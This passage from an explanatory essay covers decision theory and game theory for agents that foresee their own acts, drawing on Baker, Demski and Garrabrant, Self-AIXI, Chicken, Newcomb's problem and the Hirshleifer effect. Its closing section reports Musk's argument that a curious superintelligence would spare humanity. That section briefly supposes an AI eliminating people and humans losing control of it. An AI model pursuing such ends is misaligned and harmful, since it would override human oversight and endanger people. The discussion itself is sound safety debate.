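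Ordinary knowledge can also leave some room for doubt. A writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, yet still sensibly consider finishing it, since he might find the willpower this time. Baker therefore restates two of his premises in terms of certainty. Under the revised first premise, an agent who is non-deliberatively certain that she will do something can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it. Under the revised third premise, an omniscient agent is non-deliberatively certain, for every possible act, whether she will do it.

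An omniscient agent has to be certain of her beliefs because she knows that she is omniscient, so any evidence against them must be misleading. She also has to know long combinations of truths. If she gave each of a thousand unrelated truths a credence of 0.999, her credence that all of them were true would be only about 0.37.

### Why she would reason like a fatalist

The philosopher David Hunt objected that arguments like Baker's depend on the fatalist fallacy of inferring that whatever will happen is inevitable. "She will order the pineapple" doesn't imply "she can't avoid ordering the pineapple", so it is a mystery why a perfectly rational agent who believed the first would have to believe the second. Baker agrees that he can't just assume the agent would have to, and tries to derive it from weaker claims.

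Let p be the claim that she orders the pineapple, and let ¬p stand for an alternative, such as ordering the melon. Bel(p) means that she believes p, and Dec(p) means that she decides to make p true. □p means that p is inevitable for her, in the sense that it holds in every future she can bring about from now on.

| Step | Claim | In words |
|---|---|---|
| i | p → Dec(p) | If she orders the pineapple, she decides to |
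| ii | p → Bel(p) | If she orders it, she believes that she will |
| iii | Bel(p → Dec(p)) | She believes step i |
| iv | Bel(p) → □Bel(p) | If she believes that she will order it, she has no power to change that belief |
| v | Bel(p → Dec(p)) → □Bel(p → Dec(p)) | She has no power to change her belief in step i either |
| vi | □((Bel(p) & Bel(p → Dec(p))) → ¬Dec(¬p)) | While she holds both beliefs, she can't decide on the melon |
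| vii | p → □¬Dec(¬p) | If she orders the pineapple, she has no power to decide on the melon |
| viii | (p & □¬Dec(¬p)) → □p | If she orders it and can't decide otherwise, her ordering it is inevitable |
| ix | p → □p | If she orders it, her ordering it is inevitable |

Step i holds because ordering lunch is an intentional act, and steps ii and iii hold because she is omniscient. Baker defends steps iv and v by arguing that nobody can rationally revise a certainty, or change at will a belief that didn't come from a decision. Step vi holds because coherence rules out intending to do what she is certain she won't do. People sometimes do this out of panic or wishful thinking, but a perfectly rational agent is subject to neither. Step vii follows from the first six. Step viii holds because, if she can't decide on the melon, she could get it only by luck, and she doesn't have that luck in a world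 where she orders the pineapple.

Baker allows that there are other possible worlds in which the agent orders the melon and has foreseen that instead, but he keeps her present belief fixed and asks what she can do while she has it. One could object that we don't usually keep someone's whole state of mind fixed when we ask what she is able to do. A diner who loathes melon is able to order it, even though she won't choose to while she loathes it. If we allow that the agent could have ordered the melon and would then have foreseen that, step iv no longer holds. The derivation shows that she can't coherently change her mind, but it is less clear that she couldn't have done otherwise.

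### Choosing without deliberating

Another reply is to reject the second premise. Peter Railton has argued that acting rationally depends on unreflective dispositions to do what the reasons favour. Conscious deliberation serves to correct those dispositions when they go wrong, so an agent who knows it never makes mistakes doesn't need to deliberate.

Baker answers that the premise requires only that the agent be able to deliberate, and that deliberation is as clear a case of a rational capacity as any. He admits that "able" is ambiguous, since omniscience might stop her from using an ability she still has. His argument may therefore fail on some readings of the word, although he thinks the theories he is attacking can't use those readings.

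Railton's reply matters more for the value of information than for those theories. Good's theorem requires an agent who will take the best act, but it doesn't require the agent to deliberate. The machine that bet on the unmarked clock took the best act without deliberating. An agent who couldn't deliberate could still have a choice in this sense.

An omniscient agent might also base all her knowledge of her own acts on decisions, if she began in ignorance, decided what she would do at every point in her life, and only then became omniscient. Baker objects that she would have made these choices without the benefit of omniscience, and couldn't change them once she had it. Suppose she planned to order the pineapple before learning that it would be spoiled. On Thursday she will know that it is spoiled, and also that she will order it. Information could have been worth a great deal to her while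 she was planning, but by Baker's argument it is worth nothing once she is omniscient, because she can't act on it.

David Faraci suggested to Baker that an omniscient agent might foresee her own deliberation and then go through it, which would turn her prediction into a decision. Baker replies that her belief would still have other support, because she would also know what she was going to do from the state of her brain, the laws of nature and everything that would happen afterwards.

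### What happens to reasons

Baker argues against a theory of reasons that Michael Smith and others defend. It holds that a person has most reason to do something because an omniscient, perfectly rational version of her would do it or advise her to do it. If no such version of anyone is possible, the theory explains nothing. This objection would hold even if a fully informed adviser could have every first experience that Sobel and Rosati think she must miss.

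In one of the repairs Baker considers, the ideal agent might set aside her knowledge of her own choices while she deliberates, as a teacher marking essays ignores what he knows about his students' taste in music. This makes sense for the teacher because musical taste has nothing to do with the quality of an essay. But Smith can't say in advance that some of the ideal agent's knowledge is irrelevant, because on his theory her choice determines what is relevant. Baker compares this to archery, where it makes sense to adjust your aim for the wind if there is a target, but not if the bull's-eye is wherever a perfectly straight shot would have landed.

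Alternatively, the ideal agent might know everything except what she herself would do. Baker imagines that the only way to defeat an army of demons is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. Whether someone should drink it depends on whether her ideal self would fight the demons or join them. If her ideal self can't know this, she can't advise her, and the theory implies that there is no fact about whether to drink.

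If the future were undetermined, there might be no facts about the omniscient agent's future acts for her to know. But Smith would then need a different explanation of reasons to act in a deterministic world, or would have to say that nobody in such a world ever has a reason to do anything.

Finally, the theory might be based on an almost perfect agent instead. She could be unaware of what she will do, unable to control her motives by reflection, or willing to deliberate as if she didn't know what she knows. These three agents might give conflicting advice, and Baker sees no principled way to choose among them.

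Baker's argument doesn't affect the view that people should do whatever would in fact satisfy their desires, because that view doesn't need an ideal agent. Baker leaves open whether the argument affects theories that use ideal agents to explain only morality, or only what is good for a person. Their defenders might be able to justify ignoring some of the ideal agent's knowledge for other reasons.

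### Five dollars or ten

The same difficulty occurs in designing a machine that chooses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose it values each act by the probabilities of the results given that it performs the act. If it is certain that it will take the five, its credence in A, the claim that it takes the ten, is zero. Let B be the claim that it ends up ten dollars richer. Then

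$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The expected utility of taking the ten is therefore undefined, so the agent can't conclude that it is more than 5. If the agent takes the five, its prediction was correct.

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program can hardly avoid this problem, because it can deduce what the program will do. Demski and Garrabrant show that more limited reasoners can have it too. Their example is a program that searches for a proof that taking the five yields more than taking the ten, and takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. If the program proved the sentence "if it takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0", that proof would make the sentence true. The first half would be true because the program would take the five and get 5. The second half would be true because the program would not take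 the ten, and logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.

The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove that a sentence is true if provable, it can also prove the sentence itself. The program can prove such a conditional, so if it searches for long enough, it finds a proof of the sentence and takes the five.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its choice may not help. Suppose it gives a 0.1% probability to taking the ten, but thinks it would do so only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that the damage would cost it 20 in other ways. The expected utility of taking the ten is now defined, but it is −10, so the agent takes the five.

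### Three remedies

The first remedy is to ask what *would* happen if the agent took the ten, instead of conditioning on the claim that it does. Savage's theory, which Good used, works this way. If both bills are on the table, taking the ten yields 10, and the agent's credence that it will take the ten doesn't enter the calculation. Levi endorses theories that assign probabilities to the consequences of each option but not to the options themselves. Hájek has argued on other grounds that a probability conditional on a proposition can exist even when the proposition has no probability of its own.

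The remaining problem is how the agent gets these "would" claims. Demski and Garrabrant point out that they look easy to someone outside the problem, who has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can imagine replacing it with a different one. An agent that is part of the world can't observe what would follow from acts it never performs. If the world contains copies of the agent, or someone else who predicts it, it is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. People seem to make these judgments anyway. Someone who knows she will take the ten might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five", which is an odd prediction, but she still sees that taking the five would be worse.

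Another remedy is to explore at random. If the agent takes the wrong bill 1% of the time, it loses an average of five cents per choice and learns what each bill is worth. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent do something else if it is too sure of what it will do. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls the equivalent for agents that reason by proof the "chicken rule". No agent with foreknowledge could follow such a rule, because it would have to do something other than what it was certain it would do.

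An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read his character perfectly. If he occasionally stole at random, he might still be hired, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted the theft or might excuse it as a lapse. If he concluded from this that stealing was worthwhile and made it his policy, the interviewer would see that and not hire him.

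Alternatively, the agent could be unable to predict its own act, but then it would have to be ignorant of other things too. Suppose the man choosing his holiday thinks his wife is 90% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq and 10% likely if he goes to Italy. If his overall credence that she will worry is 50%, then his credence that he will go to Iraq must also be 50%. So he can't lack a credence about his own choice unless he also lacks one about whether she will worry. Baker adds that an omniscient agent's act follows from the laws of nature and the state of her brain, so she would have to be ignorant of some of these too, or fail to draw the conclusion. She could work out that she would take the ten just from knowing that it was worth more and that she always takes whatever is worth more.

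### An agent that predicts its own policy

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that relies on predicting its own behavior. AIXI plans by searching through all the actions it might take later, and has to search again after each new observation. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI keeps a weighted list of possible environments. It also keeps a weighted list of policies it might be following, which it updates as it observes its own actions. In each round, it estimates the total reward that would follow from each action if it then behaved as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

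Suppose an agent can go left, which yields 0.5 and ends the game, or right, which yields nothing now but lets it choose between rewards of 1 and 0 in the next round. AIXI values going right at 1, because it plans to take the 1. If Self-AIXI thinks there is a 60% chance that it would take the 1, it values going right at 0.6. It goes right, takes the 1, and becomes more confident that it will do so in future. If it had put the chance at 40%, it would have gone left, because it would have underestimated how well it would choose later.

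Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's in the long run. One condition is that Self-AIXI's list of policies includes the one it is following. They also compare rough approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

Self-AIXI can choose because it considers each action it could take now and uses its self-predictions only for later actions. However confident it becomes that it will take the ten, it can still calculate what taking the five would yield. An agent can therefore predict itself very well and still compare its options. This doesn't refute Baker, because predictions learned from past behaviour generally fall short of certainty.

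### Worth nothing, or without a value

Whether information has a value of zero for an agent that foresees its own act depends on how the agent treats the acts it won't perform. In the choice between the two bills, there are three possibilities:

| How the agent treats the other act | Act it is certain of | Utility of the ten | Utility of the five | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what would follow from it | Taking the ten | 10 | 5 | 0 |
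| Conditions on performing it | Taking the five | Undefined | 5 | Undefined |
| Doesn't count it as an option | Taking the five | Not considered | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent compares both acts and already knows which is better, so no signal could improve its choice. The gambler with foreknowledge who wouldn't pay for the race results was in the same position, because she compared the payoffs of betting and declining without asking how likely she was to do either. In the last row, the value is zero only because the list has one act, so Good's formula compares that act with itself. Levi wanted to avoid this kind of vacuous choice.

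In the middle row, the formula takes the larger of 5 and an undefined quantity, so its result is undefined. Suppose someone offers to tell the agent, for a dollar, which bill is which. In the first and last rows, the agent should refuse, because the information is worth less than a dollar. In the middle row, the theory doesn't determine whether it should accept. Buying the information wouldn't help, because conditionalizing never raises a credence of zero, so the expected utility of taking the ten would still be undefined.

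## Perfect prediction among other players

An agent with foreknowledge can profit from a bet on Eclipse only if somebody takes the other side. A bookmaker who knew that she could foresee the result would turn her away, because she would only ask to bet when she was going to win. Good's theorem doesn't cover this loss, because it assumes that what the agent knows affects nothing else that matters to her. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out more generally that competitors are part of an agent's environment and may react to her experiments.

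### Chicken against someone who can foresee it

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In this version her payoff comes first in each pair:

| | He swerves | He drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| She drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. Chicken has three. In two, one player drives on and the other swerves. In the third, each swerves with probability 1/2. Swerving then yields 3 or 2 with equal probability, and driving on yields 4 or 1. Both average 2.5, so neither player has a reason to change.

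Now suppose she can predict him perfectly. If he doesn't know this and keeps swerving half the time, she will drive on whenever he is going to swerve and swerve whenever he isn't. She averages 3, so her foreknowledge is worth 0.5.

If he does know, he can work out that she will swerve if he drives on (2 is better than 1) and drive on if he swerves (4 is better than 3). Driving on will therefore get him 4 and swerving only 2, so he drives on. She gets 2, which is 0.5 less than she would expect if neither of them could predict.

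She needn't be a perfect predictor for this to happen. If she acts on forecasts that are right with probability r, he expects 4r + (1 − r) from driving on and 2r + 3(1 − r) from swerving, so driving on is better for him whenever r is above one half.

Her forecast still has some use, because it stops her from driving into him. The loss comes from his belief that she can predict him. Even if that belief were wrong, he would still drive on, and she couldn't get more than 2.

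How much she loses by being a known predictor depends on what would have happened otherwise. She loses 2 if she would have been the one who drove on, and nothing if she would have swerved anyway. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that when a game has several equilibria, the choice of which ones to compare is arbitrary. The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing with the equilibrium in which both players randomise.

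### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. In *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007, first published in 1983), he used game theory to ask how a being with God's powers would act differently from us. In the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, he considered the 78 distinct games in which two players each have two options and strictly rank the four outcomes. He found six, including Chicken, in which the player known to be a predictor ends up with an inferior outcome while her opponent gets his best.

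Working through the possible rankings confirms the number. In all six cases, there are two outcomes where neither player would want to change only their own choice, one best for her and the other best for him. He can get the one he prefers by committing to his part of it. For example, a couple might want to spend the evening together, though she prefers the opera and he prefers the boxing. If he knows that she foresees his choice, he can go to the boxing, and she will join him.

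Brams mentions two more games in which the predictor does worse than her opponent, although another outcome would be better for both of them. Here is a game of that kind, again with her payoff first:

| | He chooses left | He chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses up | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| She chooses down | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If she couldn't predict him, he would choose left, because left is better for him whatever she does. She would then choose down and get 4. If he knows that she can predict him, he expects to get only 2 from left, because she will respond with down. So he chooses right, she responds with up, and she gets 2 instead of 4. Both would prefer that she choose up and he choose left, but he can't trust her to choose up if he chooses left.

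In Chicken, the predictor loses only if her opponent will really drive on, so the "always" in Gizmodo's popular account, *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken*, is too strong. If he is bluffing and will swerve at the last second, she foresees that, drives on and gets 4. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* notes that the first player to commit to driving on beats a rational opponent, so she can also win by committing before he does. But a predictor who always does what is best given her forecast has made no such commitment, so she is in effect moving second, however early she makes the forecast.

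Brams's solution is to change the rules. In his theory of moves, the players' first choices only set a starting position, and they can then take turns to switch, thinking several moves ahead. Suppose both start by swerving. If she switches to driving on, she has 4 and he has 2. He can then switch too, which leaves them both with 1, and her best move is to go back to swerving, which gives her 2 and him 4. She can foresee this, so she keeps swerving and gets 3. He reasons the same way. If he starts by driving on while she swerves, she can make a similar threat against him, so he also has a reason to settle for 3.

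Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. That seems right if each player in a normal game chooses only once, because Brams resolves the paradox by letting players choose again. His rules also let the drivers back out of the crash, which fits a strike or a standoff between governments better than two cars. Brams also describes a second paradox, in games where the extra moves provide no resolution.

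### Matching pennies and a hidden coin

The opponent wants her to foresee his choice in Chicken, but not in matching pennies. In that game, each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails. She wins 1 from him if the pennies match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, each has an expected payoff of 0.

Suppose she can see through him. What she wins then depends on how he chooses and on which kind of perfect knowledge she has:

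| How he chooses | She knows only the chances | She has foreknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 1 |
| Heads with a chance of 70% | 0.4 | 1 |
| A fair coin | 0 | 1 |

If he has a fixed habit, predicting it is worth 1 a round to her, and he would pay up to 1 a round to become unpredictable. Flipping a fair coin would be enough against an opponent who knows only the probabilities, but no randomizing device would help him against one with foreknowledge, because she would foresee its outcome as easily as she foresees his habits.

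Randomising works in matching pennies because she adjusts her choice to what she expects of him. A horse race doesn't adjust to anyone. If an agent chooses act a with probability q(a), and those probabilities don't affect the state of the world, her expected utility is

$$\sum_a q(a)\,EU(a) \;\le\; \max_a EU(a)$$

An agent who chooses between acts at random expects an average of what the acts would give her. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so she can do at least as well by taking the best act. The gambler with credence 0.6 in Eclipse expects 0.2 from betting and 0 from not betting, so she expects 0.1 if she tosses a coin to decide. When two acts are equally good, she expects the same from tossing a coin as from choosing either one.

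Brams (1983), in *Immortality and Incomprehensibility*, used the theory of random strategies to discuss Job's complaint that there are no rules in understanding God. He argued that some games call for behaviour that looks arbitrary, and that subterfuge may be the best policy in them. But in matching pennies, a being who foresaw every choice of an ordinary opponent would not need subterfuge. It could match the opponent's choice every time, and the opponent could not prevent this even if he knew his choices were foreseen.

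### Why both players can't be perfect predictors

Suppose both players claim to predict perfectly. She always chooses the side she expects him to choose, and he always chooses the opposite of the side he expects her to choose. If both forecasts were correct, their pennies would have to both match and differ, which is impossible, so at least one forecast is wrong.

Exactly one player predicts wrongly in every round. If the pennies match, she predicted him correctly and he mispredicted her, and if they don't match, it is the other way round. Their success rates therefore add up to 100%, so if she is right 90% of the time, he is right only 10% of the time.

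*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) generalised this kind of argument to anything that observes, predicts or remembers the world it is part of. Wolpert took the result to refute, in a limited sense, Laplace's claim that a sufficiently well-informed intellect could predict the whole future of a deterministic universe. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) presents the main results more simply.

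A device, in this theory, has a setup, which includes the question someone puts to it, and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. It can infer some quantity if, for each value the quantity might take, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. Wolpert proves two theorems about such devices:

1. For every device, there is something it can't infer. One example is its own conclusion. Ask it whether it is about to answer no. If it answers yes, it is wrong, and if it answers no, it is also wrong.
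2. Two devices can't infer each other if they are "distinguishable", meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Ask Bob whether Alice is about to answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob is about to answer no. If Alice answers yes, a correct Bob also answers yes, which makes her wrong. If she answers no, a correct Bob answers no, which makes her wrong again.

Neither proof relies on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of computers. Even giving the device the correct answer beforehand wouldn't help, because the theorems concern the conclusion it finally reaches. Adding a second device to cover the first one's blind spot doesn't help either, since the two together count as one device with a blind spot of its own. But the second theorem requires the devices to be independent. If the setup of one partly controls the setup of the other, each may be able to infer the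 other.

This also affects the definition of foreknowledge. If the conclusion is something the agent says aloud, she can know that she is about to give a wrong answer. But suppose someone wires a lamp to her brain so that it lights at noon if and only if she is certain at noon that it is off. If she is certain that it is off, it is on and she is wrong. Otherwise it is off and she isn't certain of that, so her foreknowledge is incomplete. An agent who is part of the world can therefore have complete foreknowledge only if the world contains nothing that reads her beliefs and does the opposite, such as this lamp or an opponent in matching pennies who can read her mind and wants to mismatch.

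The difficulty doesn't arise in every game. Two players who both want their pennies to match can foresee each other without contradiction. So can two drivers in Chicken, as long as one will swerve and the other will drive on. Their foreknowledge doesn't determine which one swerves.

### Two farmers and a weather forecast

In both of these games, one player can gain at the other's expense. Foreknowledge can also hurt people who are trying to help each other.

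Suppose two farmers have fields on opposite sides of a hill. If the summer is wet, one will harvest 100 and the other nothing, and if it is dry, it will be the other way round. Each kind of summer has probability 1/2, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he ends up with. On his own, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree in the spring to split the harvest equally, each is certain of 50, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

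Now suppose that before they can agree, an infallible forecaster announces what the summer will be like. The farmer who is going to harvest 100 no longer has any reason to share it. One will have a utility of 10 and the other 0, so before the announcement each expects 5. Sharing would have given each of them 50, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07. The forecast therefore lowers each farmer's expected utility by about 2.07, even though it is free and true. Either would give up as much as 25 of his 50 to prevent the announcement, since the remaining 25 would still give him a utility of 5.

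Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer observed that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep the future secret until they had traded. He distinguished foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something everyone will see in time, from the discovery of facts that nature won't reveal by itself, such as the millionth digit of pi.

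The value of foreknowledge depends on who has it and who knows about it. Suppose only the first farmer can foresee the weather. If nobody suspects this, she will agree to share when she is going to harvest nothing and refuse when she is going to harvest 100. If the second farmer finds out, he will realise that she accepts only when he would lose 50 by sharing, and he will withdraw his offer.

| Who can foresee the weather | First farmer expects | Second farmer expects |
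|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| The first farmer, secretly | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| The first farmer, and the second knows it | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

As in Chicken, she gains from foreknowledge while it is secret and loses once he knows she has it.

If the farmers have already made a binding agreement, the forecast does no harm, but it helps only if they can do something about the weather. Suppose a warning would let the unlucky farmer save 30 of his harvest. If the forecast comes before any agreement, each farmer has an expected utility of (10 + √30)/2, or 7.74, which is better than the 7.07 they would get by sharing in ignorance. If the warning would save less than about 17, they would be better off sharing in ignorance than hearing the forecast before they agree. It would be best to agree first and hear the forecast afterwards, because they would then share 130 and have a utility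 of 8.06 each. *The Two Faces of Information* studies the same trade-off in a model of a whole economy, where public information helps people to protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another.

Hirshleifer was mainly concerned with the opposite problem, that people spend too much on foreknowledge. In his example, everyone will have 200 units of corn in one state of the world and 80 in the other. Someone who privately learns that the first state is coming can sell her claim to the 80, which she knows is worthless, and buy a claim to another 133 units in the first state. If everybody learns it at once, prices adjust immediately and everyone keeps their 200, so the news is worth nothing to them as a group.

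He also applied this to horse racing. Suppose that a race costs $100 to run and that knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. The race might still go ahead if several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse. They can't all be right, so the race depends on their disagreement. If everyone foresaw the result, nobody would take the bets.

### Paying not to look into a box

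The player who faces a perfect predictor may also have reason to avoid information. In a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, she can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Suppose his predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever she chooses, and she values only money.

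An evidential reasoner takes one box, because she judges an act by what she should expect given that she performs it. If she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that it contains the million, so she expects $990,000. If she takes both, the chance is only 1%, so she expects $11,000.

Now suppose she can look inside the closed box before choosing. If she sees a million, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she sees nothing, taking both gives her $1,000 instead of nothing. She can tell in advance that she will take both whatever she sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. If she looks, she therefore expects only $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. The more accurate the predictor, the closer this amount gets to $999,000. (With a perfect predictor, seeing a million and then taking both boxes would have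 probability zero, which brings back the undefined utilities of the agent who was certain that she would take the five-dollar bill.)

A causal reasoner judges an act by what it would bring about. She replies that nothing she does now can change what is in the box, because the predictor has already left. Taking both boxes therefore leaves her $1,000 richer than taking one, whatever the box contains. If her credence that the million is there is m, she expects 1,000,000m + 1,000 dollars whether or not she looks, so looking is worth nothing to her. In her view, the evidential reasoner is paying $979,000 to avoid bad news about something that has already happened.

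The causal reasoner has to admit that people who reason as she does usually leave with $1,000 and that people who take one box usually leave with a million. She blames the predictor for rewarding what she considers a mistake. If she could act before he made his prediction, she would agree with the evidential reasoner that it was worth paying a large sum to bind herself to taking one box, because this would cause him to put the million in. A blindfold alone would not help her, since she would still take both boxes.

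Looking has negative value for the evidential reasoner because it is evidence that the box is empty, though it doesn't cause the box to be empty. Good's proof, which follows Savage, assumes that deciding to look doesn't change the agent's credences about the boxes. Only the causal reasoner accepts this assumption, so their disagreement about the blindfold is about when the theorem applies.

An agent with foreknowledge who had to choose between the boxes would be worse off than either of them in one respect, because she already knows what is in the closed box and can't choose not to find out. If she compares the outcome of each choice, she takes both boxes, and an accurate predictor will have left the closed box empty. Further information is still worth nothing to her, but she might have been $999,000 richer without her foreknowledge.

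Brams treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a two-sided version of Newcomb's problem. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose each player cooperates only if they expect the other to, and each predicts correctly with probability p. The expected payoff, calculated evidentially, is 3p + (1 − p) for cooperating and 2p + 4(1 − p) for cheating, so cooperating is better if p is above 3/4. In this game, both players benefit from being known predictors. A causal reasoner would object again that cheating yields 1 more whatever the other player has done.

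### When extra information can't hurt

The harm in Chicken appeared when we compared a game in which nobody could predict with one in which everyone knew that she could. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) argues that this comparison isn't a fair way to value her information, because the other player's knowledge changes too. He puts both situations into one larger game, in which the other players don't know which situation they are in. He proves that if one player's information improves and everyone else's stays the same, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium.

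In Chicken, suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that she can predict him. In one equilibrium, he still drives on half the time, and she averages 3 if she can predict him and 2.5 if she can't. If she can't, she swerves only a quarter of the time, which keeps him indifferent between driving on and swerving. If he thinks the chance is higher than one third, he always drives on, and she gets 2 whether or not she can predict him. His suspicion may greatly reduce her payoff, but within any one of these games she never does worse by having the ability.

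The reason is close to the one behind Good's theorem. If the other player doesn't know that she can foresee his choice, he can't make his choice depend on that fact, so his behaviour is fixed from her point of view. She could always ignore her forecast and do what she would have done without it. If he does know, he can take her foresight into account when he chooses, and she can't credibly promise to ignore the forecast once she has it.

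Bertschinger and his co-authors illustrate this with two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first one's output before choosing its own, and the first knows this, the first produces 6. The second's best response is 3, so the first earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without seeing its rival's choice.

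They then ask when small improvements in information can hurt. Let V be a player's expected utility in equilibrium, f the amount of information she has by some chosen measure, and θ a list of numbers that specifies the game, including how noisy her signals are. For a small change δθ, they define the value of information as

$$\frac{\langle \nabla V,\, \delta\theta\rangle}{\langle \nabla f,\, \delta\theta\rangle}$$

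which is the change in her expected utility per unit change in her information. The gradient ∇V is the direction in which V increases fastest, and ∇f is the same for f. Unless the two point in exactly the same direction, some small change will raise her information and lower her expected utility. They prove that this is possible in nearly every game unless there are limits on how the game may change.

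Bertschinger and colleagues therefore don't show that information is usually harmful. Even a lone gambler could lose from a change of this sort, if her newspaper replaced a sentence about the race with three sentences about the weather. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows that a single decision maker can't be worse off if the only change is to remove noise that someone had added to her signal. With several players, a player can be worse off even then, as the second firm was.

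*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which more information benefits every player. In these games, one combination of payoffs is best for everybody at once, so nobody has a reason to exploit what the others know. An example is two friends who have forgotten which of two cafés they agreed to meet at. If each guesses, they meet half the time, but if one can foresee where the other will go, they always meet, so the friend whose choice is foreseen would welcome it.

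### Being unpredictable and being surprised

A player can be unpredictable to others without surprising himself, because how surprising a move is depends on what the person observing it already believes. The mismatcher in matching pennies could toss a coin a thousand times before play begins and memorise the results. He would then know all of those moves in advance, but each would still have a surprisal of one bit for an opponent who hasn't seen the list. Someone watching a recorded football match wants to be surprised but doesn't need to be unpredictable, so she enjoys it even if all her friends know the score and can predict exactly when she will shout.

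Unpredictability is usually useful as a means to some other end, and only against certain opponents. A column published by INFORMS (2011), a professional society for operations research, considers a version of Chicken in which the last driver to turn away wins. If a driver's rival learns that he always turns two seconds before the crash, the rival can wait until 1.9 seconds before it and win without extra risk. The driver should therefore hide his limit, perhaps by wearing a helmet or appearing to be insane. But a driver who has decided not to turn at all wants his rival to know it. In the version with payoffs from 1 to 4, he gets 4 if his rival can predict him and expects 2.5 if neither driver can predict the other, so being predictable is worth up to 1.5 to him.

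An agent with foreknowledge can have the same reasons as anyone else to keep her plans secret, but she might be unable to hide them from a mind reader. Suppose she plays the mismatcher against someone who reads thoughts but can't otherwise foresee anything. An ordinary player could protect himself by flipping a coin to decide after his opponent had chosen, because he wouldn't know the result when his opponent read his mind. The agent would already know how the coin would land, so her opponent could read the result in her mind and match it. She would have to not know the result to stop losing 1 a round, so she might be willing to pay for ignorance even if she took no pleasure in being surprised.

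## Whether a superintelligent AI would value novelty

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) safe by making it curious. NBC San Diego reported that he expected a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity". Fortune (2023) quoted his reason, that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He preferred this plan to programming an AI with moral rules, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

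Musk intended to build curiosity into the AI. A stronger claim is that any sufficiently intelligent mind would value discovery and novelty without being designed to. Even if that claim is false, a company might manage to train an AI to be curious, so it also matters whether a curious AI would want people around.

### What Musk says now

Musk was still making the argument in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he derived it from xAI's mission to understand the universe. He said an AI with that mission would want to see how humanity develops. Eliminating people would free enough material for only a few more robots, all alike, and the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity". He also said that these were only probabilities, and that he didn't expect humans to stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

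In October 2026, Elon Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that truth-seeking and curiosity were still the most important principles for AI safety. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he compared humanity's future to the position of chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

Musk gave a different reason in December. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that he suggested humans could be a safeguard if digital intelligence proved unreliable. An AI might want that safeguard without being curious about people, though an AI with foreknowledge would know whether it was ever going to need it. In the same interview, according to iFeng's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), Musk guessed that aliens might find humans too primitive to contact, just as sailors might look once at an island of chimpanzees and leave. If so, a superintelligence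 would seem to have little reason to keep observing humans.

### More interesting than what?

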